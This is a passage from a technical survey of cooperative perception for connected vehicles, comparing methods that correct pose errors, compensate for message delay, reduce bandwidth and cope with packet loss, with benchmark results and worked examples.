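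This method reached an AP@0.7 of 52.6 in simulation, compared with 22.3 for the ego vehicle alone. Much of the gain comes from the pose estimates rather than the new fusion network. ERMVP, an existing fusion method, scored 57.9 with exact poses, 27.3 with noise of 1 metre and 1 degree, and 47.1 with poses from the LiDAR network. The test on real data is weaker. V2V4Real has no repeated drives to train on, so the researchers added noise to the recorded poses and derived each confidence value from the true error, which a real vehicle would not know.

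### Correcting boxes separately from features

The ego vehicle can still move a misplaced box, but it cannot easily separate misaligned feature maps once they have been mixed. *CoRA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore processes features and boxes in parallel. One branch fuses selected features. The other compares a grid of the collaborator's detections with the ego vehicle's own and predicts a separate shift for each cell. Non-maximum suppression then merges the boxes from both branches.

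This method estimates a separate shift for each cell, so it does not have to find a single relative pose that fits the whole scene. But the ego vehicle does not detect a hidden pedestrian, so the network has to infer the shift there from nearby objects or from patterns it learned in training.

On OPV2V, the method's AP@0.7 falls from 0.866 with exact poses to 0.720 with errors of 0.4 metres and 0.4 degrees, and to 0.654 at 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees. The ego vehicle alone scores 0.685, so cooperation again stops helping at about 0.5 metres and 0.5 degrees. At 0.4 metres and 0.4 degrees, the nine other methods compared already score below the ego vehicle alone. The paper's introduction attributes the score of 0.866 to "extremely adverse conditions", but the results table gives it for exact poses.

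Adding the box branch to the finished feature branch raises AP@0.7 from 0.537 to 0.586, or about 5 points. Chen and colleagues credit the box branch with a gain of 14 AP points on DAIR-V2X at a position error of 0.4 metres and a heading error of 0.4 degrees, but that is the whole system's advantage over a single vehicle.

The comparison with CoAlign is also doubtful. Chen and colleagues report an AP@0.7 of 0.485 for CoAlign on OPV2V at the highest noise level, where its developers report 0.868. *CoAnchor* reports 0.749 at the same noise level, even with an added 100-millisecond delay. The 0.485 figure is lower than what CoAlign's developers measured with the pose correction switched off, so the rerun probably used a different training procedure or did not apply the correction properly.

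### Why correct matches are hard to find

All methods that compare objects need enough of them, spaced far enough apart. If the road at the junction is empty except for the hidden pedestrian, these methods cannot correct anything. A single shared car can in principle determine the relative pose, because its box has both a position and a heading, but an error in that box would go undetected. If two shared cars are 6 metres apart in a queue and each box has an error of 0.2 metres on each axis, their positions determine the heading only to within 3.8 degrees. A heading error of that size displaces an object 50 metres from the collaborator by 3.3 metres.

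FreeAlign then discards the message, while *CoAnchor* keeps the reported pose if it has fewer than three matched cars. Keeping the reported pose is better when satellite positioning works well but more dangerous when it does not.

Regular layouts can produce matches that are wrong but consistent. In a row of cars parked 2.5 metres apart, a position error of more than 1.25 metres along the row brings each received box closer to the neighbouring car than to its own. The correction then leaves the collaborator's estimated position off by one parking space, yet nearly all the boxes line up. Giving less weight to outliers does not help, because the wrong matches agree with one another.

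FreeAlign can have this problem even with the three cars in the worked example. Car C is exactly midway between A and B, so all the distances stay the same if A and B swap places, and the collaborator could be on either side of the road. In tests by Lei and colleagues on DAIR-V2X, the relative pose was wrong in 31% of cases when the search started from a single pair of boxes and compared only distances. Checking several pairs at once reduced this to 1.4%, and the learned descriptions reduced it to the 0.46% reported above.

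Moving cars cause errors in the correction if the two vehicles detected them at different times. Suppose all three shared cars are driving east at 50 kilometres per hour and the collaborator's data are 50 milliseconds older than the ego vehicle's. The received boxes for these cars are 0.7 metres too far west, so the correction moves the collaborator 0.7 metres east to compensate. This lines up the moving cars but puts the parked cars and the pedestrian out of place. The ego vehicle can avoid this by comparing the message with its own boxes from the time the collaborator's data were captured, which requires accurate timestamps from both vehicles.

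Large pose errors prevent correct matching. *CoAnchor* considers only boxes within 4 metres of each other as possible matches, so it would find no correct matches for the car parked in Hong Kong, whose satellite position was about 8 metres off. A heading error can have the same effect for distant objects, since an error of 3 degrees shifts a car 80 metres from the collaborator by 4.2 metres. Errors this large require a method that ignores the reported pose, such as FreeAlign or LiDAR positioning.

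### Checking the matches over time

*CoAnchor* shows how much wrong matches and poor boxes matter on real data. It tests TraF-Align, which compensates for delay but not for pose error, with CoAlign's correction added. The table shows AP@0.7 (from 0 to 100) on V2V4Real with a 100-millisecond delay. The ego vehicle alone scores 40.6.

| Added pose noise | Without pose correction | With pose correction |
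|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 43.9 |
| 0.3 m, 0.3° | 37.5 | 41.1 |
| 0.6 m, 0.6° | 34.9 | 37.4 |

With no added noise, the correction removes about two thirds of the benefit of cooperation. At the highest noise level it helps, but not enough to reach the baseline. On the simulated OPV2V data, the same combination loses only 0.6 points without added noise and gains 11.6 at the highest noise level. A correction that barely reduces performance in simulation can therefore reduce it substantially on the road, where the detected boxes are less accurate.

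In one failure that the developers examined, a single wrong match caused most of the error. That match was also the least consistent over time, so their method uses consistency over time to identify bad matches. It matches cars by position, velocity and the arrangement of their neighbours, then aligns their paths over several frames. It predicts where each matched car should be now and compares the prediction with what the ego vehicle currently detects. It then gives less weight to matches whose predictions disagree with the detections and recalculates the pose.

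| Dataset and AP@0.7 | Ego vehicle alone | Cooperation, no added faults | Cooperation, 100 ms delay, 0.9 m, 0.9° |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V (simulated) | 72.4 | 92.1 | 89.4 |
| V2V4Real (real) | 40.4 | 50.6 | 45.0 |

These are the best results among the methods tested under combined faults. Cooperation still helps at a noise level beyond the range of most earlier tests, but on real recordings it loses more than half of its benefit. The comparison somewhat favours *CoAnchor* because two competing methods, ERMVP and CoST, were trained only on exact poses. Some of *CoAnchor*'s settings were also tuned on V2V4Real training data with the same delay and noise as one of its main tests.

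### Computing time

The time a correction takes adds to the message age. *CoAnchor* takes 52 milliseconds per frame for the whole detection process, compared with 111 for V2X-ViT and 122 for TraF-Align. Rechecking the matches takes only about 2 of those 52 milliseconds, because the method works with a few dozen boxes rather than entire feature maps.

Searching without a starting pose takes longer. If each vehicle detects 30 cars, FreeAlign has 900 possible first pairs, and it must repeat the search for every collaborator and every past frame it considers. Lin and colleagues found that FreeAlign averaged 88 milliseconds, nearly a full frame, while the fastest LiDAR positioning network averaged 8 milliseconds. Lei and colleagues suggest using GNSS to narrow the search when a signal is available. That would save time on open roads, but between tall buildings the vehicle would often still need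 the full search.

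## Predicting the present from late messages

Even with a perfect relative pose, a late message shows objects where they used to be. The ego vehicle therefore has to estimate what the collaborator's data would look like now.

The ego vehicle can correct for its own movement by shifting the received map. This requires only its change in pose over a fraction of a second, which wheel sensors and an IMU measure well even when satellite positioning is poor. If the vehicle drives 7 metres in that time and measures the distance with a 1% error, the map is off by 7 centimetres.

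The movement of other road users has to be predicted. For finished boxes, the simplest method is the one in *FFBL-Coop*, which assumes constant velocity:

p⁺ = p + v Δt

Here p is the position the collaborator reported, v is the velocity it estimated, Δt is the message age and p⁺ is the predicted position.

### A braking car in a message 500 milliseconds old

The car hidden behind the building measures 4.5 by 1.8 metres and is driving towards the junction at 50 kilometres per hour. Suppose the roadside unit sends the car's box and velocity, and the ego vehicle uses them 500 milliseconds later. If the car keeps its speed, it has moved 6.94 metres and no longer overlaps the old box. The formula moves the box forward by the same distance.

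If the driver brakes just after the roadside unit senses the car, the message won't reflect the braking. The formula then places the box too far ahead by ½aΔt², where a is the deceleration. The same expression gives the sideways error when the car starts to turn, with a as the sideways acceleration.

| What the car does after sensing | Error of the old box (m) | Error of the predicted box (m) | IoU of the predicted box |
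|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 6.94 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Brakes normally (3 m/s²) | 6.57 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Brakes hard (8 m/s²) | 5.94 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Enters a bend (3 m/s² sideways) | 6.94 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Normal braking leaves the predicted box well above an IoU of 0.7, but an ordinary bend does not. A sideways error of only 0.32 metres is enough to lower a car's box to 0.7, and the bend also changes the car's heading by 6 degrees, which is not included in the table. The position error grows with the square of the delay. At the 893 milliseconds that CoSDH's data took in the CooperScene tests, hard braking would put the box 3.2 metres too far ahead.

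The predicted speed is also wrong. After half a second of hard braking, the car is travelling at 36 kilometres per hour, but the ego vehicle still assumes 50. If this car were ahead of the ego vehicle in the same lane, both errors would make the gap look safer than it is.

The example so far assumes that the collaborator knows the car's velocity exactly. If the collaborator instead calculates velocity from two detections 100 milliseconds apart, each with a random error of 0.2 metres along the road, the predicted position has a standard deviation of 1.6 metres. Fitting a straight line to four detections reduces this to 0.6 metres, but using a longer history makes the estimate slower to respond to a change in speed. If the car had already been braking hard for 300 milliseconds when the roadside unit sensed it, the four-detection fit would place the car 1.6 metres too far ahead, compared with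 1.2 metres for two detections.

Prediction cannot add an object that the message does not contain. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the ego vehicle receives the first detection 500 milliseconds after the pedestrian comes into the roadside unit's view, and calculating a velocity from two frames takes another 100 milliseconds. A car that comes into view at 50 kilometres per hour travels 8.3 metres in those 600 milliseconds.

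A wrong timestamp makes the prediction stop short or overshoot. If the collaborator's clock is 50 milliseconds fast, the ego vehicle calculates a message age of 450 milliseconds instead of 500 and places the car 0.69 metres too far back. That error is close to the 0.79 metres allowed at an IoU of 0.7.

Prediction leaves a constant position error unchanged but can enlarge one that changes between messages. Suppose a second car replaces the roadside unit, and its satellite position jumps by half a metre between two messages 100 milliseconds apart. If the ego vehicle calculates velocities by comparing the two messages, it treats the jump as movement and places the predicted boxes for parked cars 3 metres out of position. The second car can avoid this by sending velocities it calculated using its own wheel sensors and IMU.

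### Early methods: encoding the delay, rebuilding the map, moving its contents

Feature maps have no explicit velocities, so a network has to learn how their contents move. V2X-ViT (2022) gives the fusion network the message age as an input. It converts the age into a list of sines and cosines, passes them through a trained layer and adds the result to every cell of the received map. However, it uses only one frame from each collaborator. A single LiDAR sweep shows a car's position and heading but reveals little about its speed, so the network can do little more than assume typical movement.

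Xu and colleagues measured the effect on V2XSet. At 400 milliseconds, encoding the delay raised AP@0.7 only from 0.458 to 0.478.

*Latency-Aware Collaborative Perception* (Lei, Ren and colleagues, 2022) introduces SyncNet, which instead estimates movement from several past frames. The ego vehicle stores the collaborator's last three feature maps. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one frame to the next, processes them in order and predicts the next map. It then feeds each prediction back in as input until it reaches the present. A parallel branch predicts the attention weights, so fusion can rely less on areas where the predicted features are poor.

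SyncNet then blends the predicted map with the latest one received:

F = M ⊙ F_predicted + (1 − M) ⊙ F_received

M holds a weight between 0 and 1 for each cell, and ⊙ multiplies cell by cell. A small network computes the weights from the two maps and the delay. Lei and colleagues added this step because, at short delays, the prediction introduced more error than the delay itself.

The SyncNet paper tested its method on V2X-Sim with delays of up to ten frames, or two seconds. SyncNet raised AP@0.7 by up to 12.6% over the same fusion method without compensation and stayed above the single-vehicle baseline at every delay. The paper plots the scores but doesn't give exact values at zero or two seconds. In two seconds, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 28 metres, nearly half the width of the test area. SyncNet is unlikely to have predicted the positions of cars moving that fast accurately,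 so much of the remaining benefit probably came from slow and stationary cars.

FFNet moves part of the work to the sender. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-Based Feature Fusion for Vehicle-Infrastructure Cooperative 3D Object Detection*, have the roadside unit compare two consecutive LiDAR frames and estimate how fast each value in its feature map is changing. It sends this rate of change, F′, along with the map, and the ego vehicle extrapolates:

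F(t + Δt) ≈ F(t) + Δt · F′(t)

The roadside unit does not need the delay in advance, so it can send the same broadcast to receivers with different delays. Training the prediction step requires no labelled objects, because the roadside unit's own later frames provide the targets.

The table gives mean average precision for cars on DAIR-V2X, at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for boxes seen from above. The ego vehicle alone scores 52.2 with the same type of detector.

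| Delay (ms) | Without prediction | With FFNet's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.5 | 63.5 |
| 100 | 60.4 | 63.1 |
| 200 | 57.9 | 63.2 |
| 300 | 55.8 | 61.2 |
| 500 | 54.2 | 59.1 |

The prediction recovers 94% of the loss at 200 milliseconds but only 53% at 500. One likely reason is that training covered only one or two frames ahead. Another is that the straight-line formula changes each cell at a constant rate, so it can't represent a cell just in front of a moving car, which should fill as the car arrives and empty once it has passed.

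Yu and colleagues also tried having the ego vehicle estimate the rate of change from the compressed maps it receives. With messages of the same size and a 300-millisecond delay, this scored 58.0, compared with 61.2 when the roadside unit estimated the rate from raw points. Estimating it on the vehicle also requires an unbroken series of messages.

FFNet's standard message is about 120 KB. Sending it at the 1.6 Mbps measured over C-V2X would take 0.6 seconds, longer than any delay in the test. A version compressed to 17 KB could be sent within one frame, and it scored only 0.3 points lower at a delay of 200 milliseconds.

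Real messages also arrive at irregular intervals, whereas SyncNet assumes equal steps. *Asynchrony-Robust Collaborative Perception via Bird's Eye View Flow* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) presents CoBEVFlow, which handles irregular timing. Each collaborator sends the regions of its map that probably contain objects, with a box for each. The ego vehicle links each box to the nearest one in the collaborator's next message, if that box lies roughly ahead of or behind the first. A network uses the linked positions, headings and exact timestamps to predict where each object is now. The ego vehicle then moves the features inside each box to the predicted position and leaves the background in place.

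CoBEVFlow moves features, which preserves their values, while SyncNet regenerates the whole map and can add noise even where nothing has moved. But CoBEVFlow depends on correctly linking each car's boxes between messages. If a car travels more than half the distance to the next car between two messages, the nearest box may belong to a different car.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on DAIR-V2X and on IRV2V, a simulated dataset they created with irregular delays. At an expected delay of 500 milliseconds on IRV2V, it outperformed the other methods by more than 18.9%. With a delay of 300 milliseconds and an added disturbance of 200, AP@0.5 fell by only 0.25%. Neither figure compares cooperation with the ego vehicle alone.

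How2comm, also from 2023, combines motion compensation with a way to send less data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *CATNet* with delay and pose noise and found almost no benefit in AP@0.5. It scored 0.739 on OPV2V, compared with 0.738 for the ego vehicle alone, and 0.624 on DAIR-V2X, compared with 0.625. In AP@0.7, it beat the ego vehicle alone by 0.053 on OPV2V and 0.026 on DAIR-V2X. These scores come from the developers of a competing method, so they may understate what How2comm can do.

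### Newer methods: following predicted paths

For each cell of the current map, *TraF-Align* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2025) searches earlier maps for the places from which an object could have reached that cell.

In *TraF-Align* (2025), the ego vehicle corrects several past maps from the collaborator for its own movement, then combines them. A network uses the result to predict a trajectory field, which has three numbers per cell, according to the paper's supplement. One number is high along an object's path, and the other two give the direction back along the path. Another network uses this field to generate sampling points for each cell. Attention then gathers the old features at those points and uses them to rebuild the features at the object's current position. Unlike CoBEVFlow, this method does not require the ego vehicle to link finished boxes.

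*DATA* (2025) applies the constant-velocity formula to features, with a learned velocity for every cell:

F(t, x + v Δt) = F(t − Δt, x)

Whatever was at position x in the old map now belongs at x + v Δt. In *Latency Robust Cooperative Perception using Asynchronous Feature Fusion*, Wang and Nordström (2025) also predict movement, but their network fuses the late features directly instead of first building an up-to-date map.

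*Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception* (2026) trains its network to reproduce the collaborator's own later map. If the target were the ego vehicle's map, the network would learn to reproduce what the ego vehicle already sees, although the purpose of cooperation is to add information the ego vehicle lacks.

CATNet (March 2026) first merges the late maps from all collaborators and stores several past versions of the result. A recurrent network compares consecutive maps to estimate movement, shifts the older features accordingly and blends them with its memory. CATNet then uses the ego vehicle's current map as a spatial reference for the prediction. Two further stages remove noise and select the most useful regions. Because CATNet merges the maps before predicting, it applies the same prediction to every collaborator's data, whether the delay is short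 or long.

Chen and colleagues also tested the parts of CATNet separately. On the simulated OPV2V data, adding the time-alignment stage to basic feature fusion raised AP@0.7 from 0.384 to 0.678, close to the complete system's 0.686. On the real recordings in DAIR-V2X, time alignment raised AP@0.7 only from 0.461 to 0.496, about a third of the complete system's gain.

*EgoRefine* (Kong, Zang and colleagues, October 2026) extends TraF-Align. The researchers argue that a collaborator's past data cannot fully show how objects' motion changes during the delay, so they also use the ego vehicle's current map. This map helps to predict the trajectory field and then corrects how far each object has moved along its path. The correction cannot shift an object sideways, so it suits a braking car better than one entering a bend. Finally, the network compares the ego vehicle's trajectory field with the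 collaborator's and uses the differences to weight the two maps in each area.

### How much accuracy the predictions recover

The table gives AP@0.7 on a scale of 0 to 100, at zero delay and at the longest delay tested. The exception is FFNet, whose single-vehicle result is available only at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Method | Dataset | Longest delay | Score at zero delay | Score at longest delay | Ego vehicle alone |
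|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2X-ViT | V2XSet (simulated) | 400 ms | 71.2 | 47.8 | 40.2 |
| FFNet | DAIR-V2X (real) | 500 ms | 63.5 | 59.1 | 52.2 |
| TraF-Align | V2V4Real (real) | 400 ms | 44.1 | 38.5 | 30.5 |
| TraF-Align | DAIR-V2X-Seq (real) | 400 ms | 58.3 | 52.0 | 40.5 |
| CATNet | OPV2V (simulated) | random, up to 500 ms | 76.3 | 62.4 | 50.9 |
| EgoRefine | V2V4Real (real) | 400 ms | 47.5 | 41.8 | 30.5 |
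| EgoRefine | DAIR-V2X-Seq (real) | 400 ms | 61.3 | 54.4 | 40.5 |

DAIR-V2X-Seq contains continuous sequences from vehicles and roadside units at junctions. Only TraF-Align and EgoRefine can be compared directly, because they use the same test procedure. The same method can score very differently under another procedure. With a 100-millisecond delay on V2V4Real, TraF-Align scores 40.0 in its developers' test and 50.8 in *CoAnchor*'s, where the ego vehicle alone also scores about ten points higher.

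Predicting from past frames helped TraF-Align tolerate delay in its test on V2V4Real. In AP@0.7, V2X-ViT fell below the single-vehicle baseline after one frame of delay. At 400 milliseconds, TraF-Align was still 8 points above the baseline, while all eight other methods were below it. In AP@0.5, all the methods stayed above the baseline, so the prediction mattered most for placing objects accurately.

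Most of TraF-Align's loss in accuracy comes with the first frame of delay. On V2V4Real, the first 100 milliseconds lower AP@0.7 by 4.2 points and the next 300 by only 1.5. Unforeseen braking cannot explain this, since even hard braking puts a car only 4 centimetres from its predicted position after 100 milliseconds. Poor speed estimates and detail lost in rebuilding the features are more likely causes. If so, better speed estimates might help more at short delays than better prediction of drivers' intentions.

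CATNet's result is harder to interpret. Its delays are drawn evenly between zero and the stated maximum, so the test of "up to 500 milliseconds" has an average delay of 250 milliseconds. All scores in this test, including the one at zero delay, include pose noise of 0.2 metres and 0.2 degrees. Chen and colleagues report the single-vehicle baseline in a separate comparison, and its score of 0.509 is low for OPV2V. *CoRA*, from the same research group, reports 0.685. If the ego vehicle alone could reach 0.685 in the CATNet test, cooperation would already score worse than the vehicle alone at the longest delays. In AP@0.5, CATNet leads its own baseline by only 0.018 (0.756 to 0.738).

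EgoRefine scores higher than TraF-Align at every delay, but it is no more robust to delay. As delay rises from zero to 400 milliseconds, both methods lose 5.7 points of AP@0.7 on V2V4Real, while on DAIR-V2X-Seq EgoRefine loses 6.9 points and TraF-Align loses 6.3. EgoRefine already leads by 3 points or more with no delay, so its advantage seems to come mainly from better fusion in general.

Using the ego vehicle's current map also helps most with objects that both vehicles can see. That map does not show the car braking behind the building, which only the roadside unit can see. Yang and colleagues point out that methods that predict at the receiver get no feedback on their errors. In their method, the ego vehicle applies a prediction only where the sender has verified it.

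## Sending less, and coping with lost packets

If a collaborator sends little enough, its data arrive within the frame and need no prediction. At the 1.6 Mbps implied by the CooperScene measurements, all collaborators together can send at most 20 KB per frame, so each has to leave out most of its feature map. Methods differ in how they choose what to send.

### Sending what the receiver cannot see

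In *Where2comm* (2022), a common baseline for later work, each vehicle computes a confidence map, which shows how confident its detector is that each cell contains an object. A collaborator sends the cells where its confidence is high and the ego vehicle's is low. At the junction, the roadside unit detects the pedestrian behind the building and the ego vehicle doesn't, so the roadside unit sends the pedestrian's cells.

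The ego vehicle's confidence is also low on an open stretch of road that it can see is empty, and it needs no help there. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoSDH*, therefore count laser points instead. The ego vehicle marks every cell where it has few points or none (the demand mask D), and the collaborator marks every cell where its detector is confident (the supply mask S). Both masks contain only zeros and ones, and the collaborator sends the cells where both are one:

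M = D ⊙ S

CoSDH also sends finished detection boxes, which use little bandwidth and can still be sent when the link has room for few features. Before sending them, the collaborator discards boxes with low confidence and multiplies the confidence of the rest by a factor below one. When two boxes overlap, non-maximum suppression then tends to keep the ego vehicle's own box, which reduces the risk that a confident but misplaced box from the collaborator replaces a correct one.

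The boxes matter most on slow links. In tests on OPV2V with four collaborators, Xu and colleagues limited Where2comm's total bandwidth to 27, 5 and 1 Mbps, and its AP@0.7 dropped by about 1.5%, 7.5% and 14.5% respectively. At the lower limits it fell below late fusion, which needs only 0.7 Mbps.

Both selection rules depend on the sender's detector. If the roadside unit has only a few points on the pedestrian and the detector's confidence stays below the threshold, the unit sends neither the features nor the box. These methods then miss the pedestrian for the same reason late fusion would.

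### Sending what is uncertain or has changed

In *COOPERTRIM* (Mukhopadhyay, Roy-Chowdhury and Qiu, 2026), the ego vehicle uses its recent history to decide how much to request. It compares its current feature map with the fused map from the previous frame and treats large differences as uncertainty. Two learned thresholds then determine what it requests, so it requests more at a busy junction than on an empty road.

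CooperTrim selects channels rather than areas. Each cell of its map holds 128 numbers, and a channel is one of those numbers across the whole map. A hidden pedestrian who appears in neither of the two maps cannot trigger a request. However, the channels the ego vehicle requests for other reasons also cover the area behind the building.

Sending the full map takes 40 Mbps. With the fusion method CoBEVT, CooperTrim reduces this to an average of 11.2 Mbps, which is seven times its training target of 1.6 Mbps. Compressing the selected channels by a further factor of 32 brings the total to about 0.6 Mbps, which is below the target.

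Most of these tests measure segmentation, in which the network labels each cell as vehicle, road or lane. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report an IoU of 54.0 for vehicles, compared with 8.6 for their adaptation of Where2comm. But that adaptation sent 39.6 of the full map's 40 Mbps, so it should have scored about as well as sending the full map. The low score probably reflects a poor adaptation.

Tang and colleagues start from the observation that a parked car needs sending only once. In CoST, the collaborator computes its current confidence E for each cell and the change D since its last transmission. It then gives the cell the weight

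M = E (1 / (ρ + 1) + ρD)

where ρ sets how much the change counts. The collaborator sends cells whose weight exceeds a threshold, and the ego vehicle reuses its stored features for the rest. The usual threshold makes messages about 60 times smaller, and on V2V4Real even a hundredfold reduction cost almost no accuracy.

When a car leaves a cell, the formula gives that cell little weight because its current confidence is low, even though the cell has changed. The ego vehicle may then keep the car at its old position on the map, unless the network that merges old and new features learns to remove it.

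### Confidence or change

CoST's developers did not link message size to delay, and neither did CooperTrim's. Yang and colleagues do so in *Fresh, Not Full* (November 2026), where they compare selection rules using the same detector and link. They took CoSDH's released network without retraining it and replayed two CooperScene scenes, with 3,936 test frames and an average of 2.5 collaborators. Every full message arrives eight frames late, which lowers 3D AP@0.7 from 23.78 to 16.99. (The 3D version of IoU also counts vertical overlap, which makes the scores low.)

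To each late message they added a small stream of current cells that arrives on time. They chose the cells at random, by the sender's confidence as in Where2comm, or by change. For each cell, change is the average absolute difference between the C numbers in the sender's current feature z and the feature h that the ego vehicle holds:

c = (1/C) Σ |z − h|

| Added stream | Size, as % of full message | 3D AP@0.7 | Share of the loss recovered |
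|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.99 | 0% |
| Random cells | 5.79 | 17.53 | 8.0% |
| Most confident cells | 3.89 | 17.25 | 3.9% |
| Most changed cells, small stream | 2.46 | 21.83 | 71.3% |
| Most changed cells | 5.79 | 22.55 | 81.9% |
| Full message without delay | – | 23.78 | 100% |

The confidence-based stream probably recovers less because 72% of the labelled objects were stationary or nearly so. A detector is often most confident about a parked car in plain view, and the late message already shows that car in the right place. The streams' different sizes do not explain the gap, since the smallest stream recovers far more than the confidence-based one.

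This comparison concerns only which cells to update once the ego vehicle has an older version of the map. Confidence may still be a good rule for choosing the content of a full message. CoSDH uses it for that, and the late messages in the test already contain the cells it selects.

Yang and colleagues also tried letting the ego vehicle choose which cells the collaborator sends, using 128 frames from the training scenes. With a stream about 3% of the full size, 3D AP@0.7 rose by 9.0 points when the sender chose cells based on what had changed, and by 1.9 points when the ego vehicle chose the cells where its own features had changed. The ego vehicle's rule comes from CooperTrim, but Yang and colleagues applied it to cells instead of channels, so the test is weak evidence about CooperTrim itself. In general, the ego vehicle does not know what the collaborator sees now, so it can only guess which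 parts of its map are out of date.

### Keep, clear, predict or send

The sender can calculate the change only if it has a record of what the ego vehicle holds. When it sends a full message every frame, it can look up the one it sent eight frames earlier. A real link cannot carry that much data, so Mirror-JEPA, the paper's main protocol, sends a full message every ten frames and small updates in between. The ego vehicle adds each update to its map, so the sender keeps a running copy of that map, called a mirror.

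The ego vehicle updates its map by a fixed rule, so a sender that knows when each message arrives can apply the same rule and obtain the same map. In the replay, the sender's copy matched the ego vehicle's map exactly in all 95,446 comparisons.

Both ends also run the same small prediction network, which moves stored features to where they should be now. For each cell, the sender then compares its current feature with three versions that the ego vehicle could produce without new data. Write the errors as d_keep for leaving the stored feature in place, d_predict for using the prediction and d_clear for setting the cell to zero. The sender chooses as follows:

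predict, if d_predict < 0.9 × min(d_keep, d_clear)

clear, if d_clear < 0.9 × min(d_keep, d_predict)

keep, otherwise

The fourth action is to send the current feature. The sender does this for the cells with the largest remaining errors until it reaches its byte limit. It considers only cells that the ego vehicle has requested and that the sender itself can observe.

Suppose the errors for a cell are 0.40 for keeping, 0.30 for predicting and 0.50 for clearing. Prediction is chosen because 0.30 is below 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36. An instruction to predict or clear takes about one byte, whereas a feature takes at least 12.

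Checking predictions against the sender's current feature is essential. When the ego vehicle filled all missing cells with unchecked predictions, 3D AP@0.7 fell by 6.7 points, even though the average feature error halved. The network had reduced errors mostly in the background. Around a moving car, it averaged over several possible positions, which flattened the peaks that the detector relies on.

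The table shows the effect of each part separately. A ghost object here is a false detection within 2 metres of a place that a vehicle left in the past 1.7 seconds.

| What the ego vehicle receives | KB per frame | AP@0.7 from above | 3D AP@0.7 | Ghost objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late full message every frame | 106 | 34.20 | 16.99 | 9,899 |
| The same, plus a stream of changes | 112 | 44.58 | 22.55 | 6,086 |
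| Full message every ten frames, plus changes | 15.3 | 43.07 | 21.36 | 6,429 |
| The same, with a mirror and clearing | 15.3 | 44.74 | 21.87 | 559 |
| The same, with prediction (Mirror-JEPA) | 15.3 | 45.29 | 21.90 | 664 |
| Full message without delay | 106 | 46.96 | 23.78 | 467 |

The mirror and the clear instruction remove nearly all the ghosts. The versions without them can send features only from cells where CoSDH's sender is confident, so they cannot erase a car that has left. Prediction adds 105 ghosts and barely improves the strict 3D score, though it raises the bird's-eye-view score by about half a point.

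Mirror-JEPA also places more moving objects correctly than late full messages do. Of 14,144 objects moving at 2 to 10 metres per second, it produced a box with a 3D IoU of at least 0.5 for 8,961, compared with 4,657 for late full messages. Its gain in 3D AP@0.7 over the version without a mirror is much less certain. The average gain is 0.54 points, but one test scene gained 2.45 points and the other lost 0.06.

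None of these comparisons includes a baseline in which the ego vehicle uses only its own sensors. They show how much of the accuracy lost to delay the protocol recovers, but not whether late full messages had reduced accuracy below that baseline.

### What the replay leaves out

The replay covers only two test scenes, and several of its assumptions favour the protocol. One is that both ends have the correct relative pose at every frame, without delay. On a real road, the ego vehicle's pose would reach the sender late and with an error. If the two ends then used different poses to shift the stored features, the mirror would no longer match the ego vehicle's map.

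The byte count is also optimistic. CoSDH compresses its features, and decompressing one cell requires the compressed values of the 5 by 5 block of cells around it, but Yang and colleagues count only the cell itself. If the sender also had to transmit the neighbours, the stream added to every late message would grow about sixfold, from 5.8% to 36% of the full size, and would arrive three frames late by the paper's delay formula. The researchers could not calculate the increase for Mirror-JEPA. They suggest that the ego vehicle could instead merge the compressed values with those it already has and decompress the whole map, but they have not tested this.

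The ego vehicle's requests take up bandwidth too. In Mirror-JEPA, each collaborator sends the ego vehicle an average of 6.2 KB per frame and receives 7.3 KB of requests. The paper counts the two directions separately, but if they share one radio channel, as they would with direct C-V2X communication, the total for 2.5 collaborators is about 33 KB per frame, well above the 20 KB limit. Choosing the cells also took 126 milliseconds per collaborator, longer than a frame, although more efficient code should shorten this considerably.

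The replay makes late messages look worse than they should because the researchers kept the eight-frame delay even though the CoSDH messages were smaller than those in the original measurements. At 1.6 Mbps, the smaller messages would arrive about three frames late with two collaborators and seven with three. This affects the recovery percentages less than the difference in delay suggests, because a three-frame delay already caused 63 to 80% of the eight-frame loss on the validation recordings.

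### Why a missing packet differs from a late one

A late message still reports where a car hidden from the ego vehicle was, so the ego vehicle can estimate where that car is now. If the message never arrives, the car is missing from the fused map, even if it is parked. If the sender retransmits the lost message, the data arrives late instead of not at all.

Losing a whole message can be less harmful than receiving it late. Without the message, the ego vehicle can still get its single-vehicle result from its own sensors, whereas outdated data can make the result worse than that. If only part of a message is lost and the receiver fills the gaps in the feature map with zeros, the fusion network may process them as empty road. A network trained only on complete maps also has not been trained on maps with such gaps.

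The effect of losing a packet depends on how the sender chose the data. Yang and colleagues tested the stream of changes added to every late message. It recovered 81.9% of the accuracy lost to delay when no packets were lost, and 64.7% when 20% were lost. The decline is roughly proportional to the packet loss, because each update is independent of the others and the next one replaces it. A 20% loss is a moderate test, since Wu, Mo and colleagues lost 38% of packets with small messages on CooperScene's real link.

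Mirror-JEPA was not tested with packet loss, and it is more vulnerable. If an instruction to clear a cell gets lost, the sender's mirror shows the cell as empty while the ego vehicle still registers a car there, so the sender detects no error to correct. The ghost car could last until the next full message that shows the empty cell, up to 1.7 seconds later. Acknowledgements would let the sender repair its mirror, but they would add network traffic, and the sender would have to wait for them.

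### Recovering whole messages from memory

*Interruption-Aware Cooperative Perception for V2X Communication-Aided Autonomous Driving* (Ren, Lei and colleagues, 2023) studies links that drop entire messages. Its method, V2X-INCOP, stores the ego vehicle's last three fused maps and uses a network to predict from them what the current fused map should contain. The ego vehicle treats this prediction as a message from an additional collaborator and learns how much weight to give it in each cell.

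In training, a second network that receives every message provides the target for the prediction. Training begins with few lost messages and gradually adds more, because starting with many made training unstable.

In the tests, each link dropped each message independently, with a probability between 0 and 90%. Averaged over these loss rates, V2X-INCOP beat the ego vehicle alone by 14.06% on OPV2V, 13.9% on V2X-Sim and 12.07% on DAIR-V2X. It is hard to infer performance in the worst conditions from these averages, but Ren and colleagues report that the method stayed well above the ego vehicle alone even at high loss rates. Storing more than three past maps brought little further improvement.

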